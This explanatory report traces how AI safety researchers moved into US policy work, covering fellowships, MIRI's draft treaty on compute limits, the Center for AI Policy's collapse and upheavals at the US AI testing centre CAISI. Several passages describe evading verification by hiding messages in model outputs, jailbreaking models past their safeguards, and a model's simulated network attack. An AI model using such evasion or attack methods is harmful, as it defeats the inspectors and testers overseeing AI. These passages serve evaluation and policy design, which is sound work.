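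Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that using the IPA was improper, but following ethics rules doesn't show whether they are strict enough.

The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan might have favoured chip controls whoever funded CSET. Even so, a large donation can plausibly have influence without anyone taking instructions, because it can help one group of experts build careers and become available for government jobs while people with other views find less support.

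Moskovitz promised in 2023 to give any returns from Anthropic to philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This makes a simple profit motive less likely, but it doesn't resolve Raji's concern about which risks receive attention.

An earlier Washington Examiner investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, looked at Horizon's fellows in November 2025. Horizon's profiles described one who worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to continue in government. Republican Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the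 newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

These examples show that fellows worked on a subject many effective altruists care about, but it is harder to tell what would have happened without them. National security hawks supported chip controls for their own reasons, and a senator who already worries about Chinese AI is more likely to want an AI fellow. Senators who host fellows would therefore often introduce AI bills even if the fellows had no effect.

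A politician may take an interest in AI before seeking dedicated staff, as Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, did. He introduced a bill in June 2026 to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He did not advertise for a fellow to work solely on AI until October, according to Irwin's *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (2026).

Emails or drafts showing that a fellow had added something the member didn't ask for would be much better evidence of influence, as would a comparison with similar offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one. The press investigations and Cruz's letters contain neither. The offices that answered Bordelon described limited or supervised roles, although they had an obvious reason to do so. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

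### After the 2024 election

The critics gained power in January 2025, when Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Trump's adviser David Sacks later blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by Moskovitz and others, Fortune (2025) reported. The fellowships kept growing anyway. Horizon's 2026 cohort had 35 people, compared with just over 80 placed in the programme's first four years combined.

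Horizon probably benefited from working with both parties. By November 2025, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Examiner's count, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy AI regulation.

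TechCongress aims to send equal numbers of fellows to each party. Its *Where They're Serving* lists eight fellows with Democrats in 2026, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee, for whom it gives no party. The Republican placements included the offices of Senators Mike Rounds and Eric Schmitt and the majority staff of the House committee on competition with China. One fellow went to the office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat.

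Horizon also found demand inside the Trump administration. In July 2026 it was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023, Zwetsloot had warned that paying too much would attract people who would not later accept a government salary. The new fellowship takes a different approach, perhaps because it needed people who could start immediately and might already have served in government.

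Fellowships still leave Congress dependent on temporary staff paid by someone else. Zwetsloot has said he hopes the fellowships will one day be unnecessary. Moran's new post is a small step towards that. Irwin reported that it appeared to be the first time a House member had directly recruited someone for their personal staff to work only on AI.

Fellows who stay in Congress face another change of power. After the November elections, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats would take over the majority in January 2027. The majority party hires most committee staff, so some Republican AI specialists could lose their jobs. They may not be able to apply for the new Democratic posts, because 80,000 Hours warns that working for one party can effectively rule a person out of many jobs with the other.

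## Why did some join think tanks and advocacy groups instead?

Think tanks and advocacy groups could hire people whom citizenship rules kept out of government, let them state their views publicly, and keep employing them after an election. But staff had far less access to officials, and their salaries often depended on a few donors. The Center for AI Policy, which a former alignment researcher founded in 2023, held 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years and then ran out of money.

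### What the jobs offered

Freedom to publish was probably the main attraction for researchers whose views went well beyond government policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt frontier AI development, which a civil servant could hardly campaign for. Its staff could also criticise official work openly, and in 2024 they told the US AI safety institute that its draft guidance on misuse should use less optimistic language and stress how uncertain model evaluations are. MIRI's *Research* lists eight such responses to agencies and senators, with six in 2024, two in the first half of 2025 and none after that, though the team published seven technical papers between May and September 2026.

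The US rule that reserves most federal jobs for citizens doesn't apply to nonprofits. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) advertised an eight-week MIRI fellowship for early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week and was remote by default. A foreign researcher could use it to try governance work without moving to the United States, although a permanent job there would still require a visa.

Elections changed which policies were worth proposing, though they did not directly put nonprofit staff out of work. In April 2025, the Center for AI Policy rewrote its model law to appeal to Republicans. The revised version relied more on private auditors and less on a new agency.

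Tax law also affects what these groups can do. Americans can deduct donations to a 501(c)(3) charity such as MIRI, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group such as the Center for AI Policy can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction and many foundations can't fund it.

Even full-time lobbyists got little attention from congressional staff. Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's executive director, described half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the staff responsible for AI. He estimated that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about the subject. Irving, by contrast, had worked alongside national security officials at UK AISI.

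### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's leaders had spent about two decades on alignment before they concluded that nobody was likely to solve it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to speed up AI, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that its last large research push, which began in 2017, had "largely failed".

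In MIRI's 2024 update, Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, gave two reasons for the new strategy. MIRI's leaders had become even less hopeful about a technical solution, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was TIME's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

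MIRI's main goal became an international agreement to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. If governments would not agree to that, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed. Irving had been much more hopeful about technical solutions when he moved.

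One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the update. They thought research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that regulators and company leaders lacked rigorous technical arguments more than they lacked public messages. They wanted MIRI to work on safety standards and how to regulate with scientific measurements.

Expectations about when human-level AI would arrive may have made the change easier to accept. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

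MIRI could afford to experiment with policy work, since it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). But it did not know whether funders of alignment research would also fund policy work, and warned that it might have to scale back drastically if they would not.

Lisa Thiergart, who founded MIRI's technical governance team in February 2024, had earlier worked with Alex Turner on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals while it runs. Other members had also done alignment research. According to MIRI's staff page, Peter Barnett had studied how AI systems learn what to value, and Aaron Scher had managed student teams working on interpretability and on models' tendency to flatter users. Joe Collman had worked on debate, the method Irving proposed. But not everyone on the team came from alignment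 research. David Abecassis had been the lead designer of a strategy video game and then studied competition between the United States and China.

The team stopped doing alignment research. MIRI says the team writes technical reports and talks to policymakers, and doesn't focus on public advocacy. Thiergart later left to develop a security standard for AI data centres, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, and advised on the EU's code of practice.

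### How could anyone check a limit on AI training?

The team's most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the total number of arithmetic operations anyone can use to train a model. The last column below is a rough calculation, not from the paper, and assumes that 16 Nvidia H100 chips each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

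| Size of training run | Proposed rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | About two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | About four years |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | – |

The treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with a smaller cluster could secretly exceed the treaty's lower limit on training compute within weeks, but would need years to reach the upper limit. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly four times as much compute as it allows.

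Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some AI research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". They propose checking compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

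Inspectors would also need to know what the monitored chips were doing. They could rerun a random sample of the operator's recorded computations and compare the answers. But two honest runs of the same model often give slightly different numbers, because chips round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

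If inspectors must tolerate small differences between results, a cheat can exploit them to hide messages in a model's outputs or to run unreported work on the same chips. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether these differences were random by running several models on several types of Nvidia chip with ordinary, unmodified software. The results matched exactly when the type of chip, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together were the same, even on different physical copies of the chip.

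The one exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order parts of the chip finish, so its results vary from run to run. A treaty could perhaps require operators to use a reproducible alternative, which already exists for at least some of these models.

Most of the conditions stay fixed while a model runs. The main exception is the number of requests processed together, which an operator could record as a whole number at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip down to the last bit, so an inspector could check a result without owning the same hardware. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small model, but Cankaya also reproduced a complete pass through it.

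This method can show whether an operator reported a computation honestly, but it can't find chips inspectors don't know about. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity. Another approach is to build secure areas into the chips, which could prove what software had run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this still needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

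The work required someone who could read low-level chip software and explain why two numbers differed in their last digit, which few lawyers or diplomats could do. But it didn't require much alignment theory, so a good hardware engineer might be at least as useful to this part of the field as a former alignment researcher.

### Thomas Larsen and the Center for AI Policy

Thomas Larsen moved from alignment research to lobbying in about a year. His MATS profile, *Thomas Larsen*, lists two fellowships, one in summer 2022 and one under Nate Soares in winter 2023. He then worked at MIRI and left to found the Center for AI Policy.

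In an undated forum comment, Larsen gave an example of how to compare passing a law with a year of alignment research. He put the law's chance of passing at about 4% and guessed that it would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected reduction is therefore 0.04 percentage points, or 400 "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of doom. Larsen called the calculation naive. It depends heavily on the estimate of how much the law would reduce the risk, which he suggested people might have to base on "vibes-based opinions". It also values the law as a whole, so a researcher deciding whether to change jobs would need to estimate how much one more lobbyist would improve its chances of passing.

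The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It wanted a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware, and be able to shut down development in an emergency. Its staff also told policymakers openly that they were worried about extinction, which many other groups avoided. After the centre hired its first professionals that winter, much of the original team left. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined as legislative director, took over and recruited experienced Washington lobbyists.

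Green-Lowe found that talking to congressional staff about a ban on superintelligence research usually brought "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while compulsory safety audits were better received. MIRI wanted the policy it thought would prevent disaster, but his centre wanted one that Congress might pass. He agreed that an enforced global moratorium would probably be more effective, but saw nothing his staff could do to bring one about.

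The centre's most concrete achievement was persuading three congressional offices to accept changes to draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power. None of those bills passed. Green-Lowe did not name the offices for fear of breaking Washington's norms, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the changes mattered.

Larsen then joined the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. Larsen and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario had reached someone more senior than most lobbyists ever meet, though reading it did not commit Vance to anything.

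Larsen was the lead author of the AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader praised the detail but objected that *AI 2040* assumes political leaders will come to share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also thought it overlooked the obvious possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies.

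### Computing power at GovAI and RAND

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) employed people to study AI policy long before governments were hiring for it. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* describes research on using computing hardware to control AI. One proposal would make cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks do with their customers. GovAI also published papers on model evaluations and on how much access outside testers need, and it planned to recruit more technically skilled visiting scholars in 2024.

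Lennart Heim is its best-known specialist in computing power. He joined on a short fellowship with limited experience, became a staff researcher, and within two years was regularly advising policymakers. He then left to lead a technical governance team at RAND, a large American think tank. Heim built his reputation in governance rather than moving there from alignment. His career suggests that think tanks could gain technical expertise by training newcomers, without recruiting established alignment researchers.

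GovAI had closer ties to government than MIRI did. It lent staff to Britain's technology department, and some former fellows took jobs at UK AISI. Others went to AI companies. The report announces the departures of three core staff members, Heim and two who went to Anthropic.

### The Center for AI Safety and California's bills

The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco kept its technical research and added policy work. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was a machine learning researcher who had created widely used tests of AI models. In 2023 the center organised a one-sentence public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it.

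Its lobbying arm then co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop and promote a bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Hollywood actors worried about their jobs joined the campaign for the bill, while large AI companies and several of California's members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out large models without considering how people used them.

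A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and broad liability for harm. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill. Safety groups had helped to get binding rules in California, while the Center for AI Policy's federal proposals did not become law.

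Green-Lowe had preferred Congress because he thought Washington could override state laws or pressure governors, as California's delegation had done with Newsom. That worry was reasonable, since Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws in 2025, although the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the measure from a budget bill.

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety expanded into national security. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organisation that would help the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and Congress understand, buy and use advanced AI. The institute's director, Isaac Harris, had spent 23 years in the navy and advised the defence secretary on China. Its chief operating officer had been acting commerce secretary, and its research director was a social scientist from RAND. The centre chose leaders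 who already knew the national security agencies rather than retraining alignment researchers. The centre's new president, Devin Kim, was an engineer who had built tools for refining xAI's models after their initial training.

### Who would pay for lobbying?

In May 2025, Green-Lowe told readers of an online forum that the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 left. It was spending $133,000 a month on a team of ten, which left it about five weeks. Some staff were already looking for other jobs, with his encouragement. They had accepted pay well below market rates, and when the centre tried offering even less in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

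A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 the centre's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI were among those that turned it down. Green-Lowe said none of them gave him a specific criticism of the centre's work. The appeal for money did not save the centre, and its staff spent their "last normal week" finishing reports and a podcast.

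In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (September 2025), a former employee put more of the blame on the centre itself. It had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. But the former employee also thought donors set too high a standard for advocacy, which got less than 3% of AI safety funding by one estimate. Donors worried that clumsy lobbying could entrench bad rules or make AI safety a partisan issue.

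Political opposition may have made donors more cautious. A government relations specialist who replied to Green-Lowe suggested that press coverage, such as Politico's, linking safety groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The specialist did not know whether this had influenced anyone's decision. Another reader suspected that donors with investments in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund the centre.

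Research groups also relied on a few donors but had more secure funding. In 2024 Open Philanthropy was about to commit enough to cover most of GovAI's costs for two years. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from one major individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported the Center for AI Policy. Losing either source could threaten its researchers' jobs, whichever party was in power.

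## What happened to researchers in the US government after January 2025?

Most technical researchers at the US AI safety institute probably kept their jobs when the Trump administration cut federal staff in early 2025, but the institute's first director left within weeks of the inauguration. The White House reportedly forced out an alignment researcher chosen to run the institute in April 2026, and his replacement resigned that July. Staff kept testing frontier models but had little say in what the government did about those models. Paul Christiano, the institute's best-known researcher, was still there in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on terms that barred him from the government's model evaluations.

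### The cuts of early 2025

Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order soon after taking office. This removed the tasks and deadlines that had justified much of the institute's hiring, though, as Fortune pointed out, it did not abolish the institute.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on 5 February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure made the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Kelly later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that had agreed to let the institute test their models. She was a lawyer and former White House adviser, not a technical researcher.

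Two weeks after she left, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 employees on probation. Some had already received verbal notice, though officials had not settled the final number. Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) put the planned dismissals at 497. Most of the institute's staff were new enough to be on probation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted".

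The confirmed cuts were much smaller. On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the planned total. Axios (2025) reported that 42 worked in offices handling the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals. Both relied on unnamed sources, and neither reported where the other 31 worked, so the institute may have lost some policy or administrative staff.

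It is unclear why NIST dismissed so few. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel agency could not order other agencies to fire people, and the National Science Foundation was already reinstating some staff. But one employee affected by the cuts complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it", so the ruling may not have been the reason.

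The figure of 497 also made the threatened loss of AI expertise look larger than it was. Frazier compared it with the 205 people who received AI PhDs in 2022, but the 497 included everyone on probation at NIST, including the staff who ran the chip subsidies. His warning about recruitment is more convincing, because anyone considering a federal AI job now had reason to doubt that it would last, even if most of the dismissals never happened.

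AI specialists elsewhere in government seem to have fared worse. The White House had counted 250 new hires by October 2024. In April 2025, Political Wire (2025) quoted a report that the new administration had "quickly pushed out" most of the AI experts hired under Biden, and that agencies were already looking for people with the same experience. These experts had used AI to shorten Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care. Probably few of them were alignment researchers.

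### A new name in June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, but Lutnick was more hostile to the old institute than British ministers had been to theirs. In a statement quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The old institute's guidance had been voluntary, so it had placed few limits on companies.

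The practical changes were modest. Slides from NIST (2025) describe CAISI as part of NIST and as the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson wanted Congress to fund the centre, so he had a reason to stress continuity, but its later work mostly supports his description.

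In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. NIST reported that when testers used a common "jailbreaking" technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a similar study of another Chinese model that November. CAISI also published work on the statistics of model evaluations and on how to monitor AI systems after release.

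These studies needed much the same skills as the institute's earlier tests, but they covered different models. In late 2024 the institute had published joint pre-release tests of American models. The individual models CAISI publicly evaluated in 2025 and 2026 were Chinese. Anyone can download most of these models, so testers did not need a company's permission. The results also supported the administration's argument that customers should choose American AI. Alignment researchers now had less opportunity to publish findings about the most capable models.

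### Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. At OpenAI, he studied whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, to learn how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. His appointment would have put an alignment researcher in charge of CAISI.

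The job went to someone else within days. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) reproduces part of The Washington Post's account, in which Burns had already started work. Mitchell, writing for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, described a change of plan before Burns had fully joined.

| | The Washington Post | The Daily Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started? | Yes, on Monday 20 April | He was in the onboarding process |
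| Who made the change? | The White House, on Thursday 23 April | The Commerce Department |
| Why? | Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic | The department wanted to "move in a different direction" |
| Who provided the account? | People who spoke anonymously | Unnamed sources and a Commerce official |

The accounts are easier to reconcile on timing than on who made the decision. Someone who started on Monday could easily still be in onboarding on Thursday. The Daily Signal corrected an earlier version of its story that said Burns would leave CAISI. The correction fits the suggestion that he had never fully taken up the post, but the official's statement does not contradict the Post's explanation for his removal.

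That explanation is plausible because the administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House acted after it "realized" where Burns had worked. But his LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic, so the Commerce officials who chose him almost certainly knew already. The department may have approved an appointment that the White House then rejected.

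Having worked at an AI company did not by itself disqualify someone, since Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and kept his post. The administration also treated Anthropic inconsistently. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, was using the company's restricted Mythos model. Even so, Anthropic researchers considering a senior government job now had good reason to fear that the White House would block them.

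### Chris Fall and the new testing agreements

The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. Fall had far more experience managing government science than Burns, but his career had not been in AI safety.

Testing expanded soon after his appointment. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had stayed out of the institute's original consortium. NIST said developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted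 that CAISI had kept evaluating models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

Later that month, the Commerce Department removed details of the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer reported that CAISI also had only a peripheral role in that summer's biggest decisions about AI models. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic models' abilities, and his staff seem to have tested one days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a contest among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's results apparently had little effect on them.

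UK AISI also seemed to do more of the most useful testing. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the companies credited UK AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is an imperfect measure, since CAISI could have reported classified findings privately. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), favours a stronger CAISI. Still, the comparison suggests that CAISI's skilled staff could not make up for its small budget and lack of authority.

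### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies much of the responsibility for reviewing frontier models. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

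A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could continue testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

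Security concerns were a reasonable argument for the pause. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed public report might show attackers which model to use. However, these concerns are a better argument for leaving out dangerous details than for withholding every result.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which allowed for keeping the most sensitive results secret. His office publicised the request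 in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Technology companies were also worried, according to *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026). Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers, so a company might submit a model and learn little about how the government tested it. That would make problems harder to fix.

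CAISI still published some work. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from seven months earlier. The assessment compares models on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

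Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In one test, the model tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders, so success in the test does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

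The Kimi report still gave the public some information about American systems, but its written findings give their scores as averages or without naming the models. Readers therefore learn how strong the leading American models are as a group but much less about any one company's product. Later CAISI publications included work on another Chinese model, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with particular tasks. NIST's list of CAISI's work shows the draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

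The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". CAISI's public model evaluations had focused on Chinese systems even before June, so the pause may have changed the public record less than the headlines suggested. Its effect on reports about American models is hard to measure because outsiders can't know which reports CAISI would otherwise have released.

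In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to study that subject and publish evaluations where appropriate. The 2025 DeepSeek study included such findings, but the main findings on GLM-5.2 cover only its abilities, safeguards and security. This omission is harder to justify on security grounds, because findings about propaganda don't help anyone launch a cyberattack.

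### A permanent office and a larger budget

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law, which would prevent officials from abolishing it on their own. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and allow it to receive $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

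That would double the "up to $10 million" that Congress provided for 2026, but only if Congress also supplied the money in a separate appropriations bill, because an authorisation bill only permits spending up to a limit. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources attributed the lower figure to House rules, which prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

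Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too. For researchers, the cap might matter as much as the budget, because extra money would be less useful if the centre could not hire enough people to design its tests.

Estimates of the funding gap with Britain vary because they count different money. The Associated Press compared CAISI's $10 million with a British budget about eight times as large. Transformer put the ratio at almost six, comparing UK AISI's £66 million (roughly $88 million) with about $15 million for CAISI. Its figure for CAISI included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, so the Associated Press's comparison probably gives a better idea of what CAISI could count on.

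Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do its existing work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". It would also provide stability, which might make the centre more attractive to specialists who had watched the events of 2025 and April 2026. The bill would not require AI companies or other parts of government to act on CAISI's findings. It called for a study of whether CAISI should have more authority and leave NIST, and some lawmakers had discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense departments. After the committee's vote, the full House and the Senate still had to pass the bill.

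### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, about three months after taking over. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) and Axios' *Scoop* both reported it that day, with statements from the Commerce Department but no explanation from Fall. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director. Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had led NIST for less than three weeks.

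A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary". The department did not say so in April, when it announced him as the next director and praised his "scientific leadership". But Raman had reportedly been reviewing candidates for several weeks, so the department may already have been planning to replace Fall when he resigned.

Khanna asked Lutnick why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. There is evidence for this in Burns's case, but Khanna wrote elsewhere in his letter that Fall resigned. The halt to publications and CAISI's limited influence would have given Fall reasons to leave, but there is no public evidence that he left because of them.

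The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Nearly four months later, there still wasn't one.

### Christiano and OpenAI

Christiano stayed through the change of president and the renaming. Transformer still described him as CAISI's head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. By September he was a senior technical adviser. MATS's undated profile, *Paul Christiano*, calls him a technical adviser, so it is unclear when he stopped being head of AI safety.

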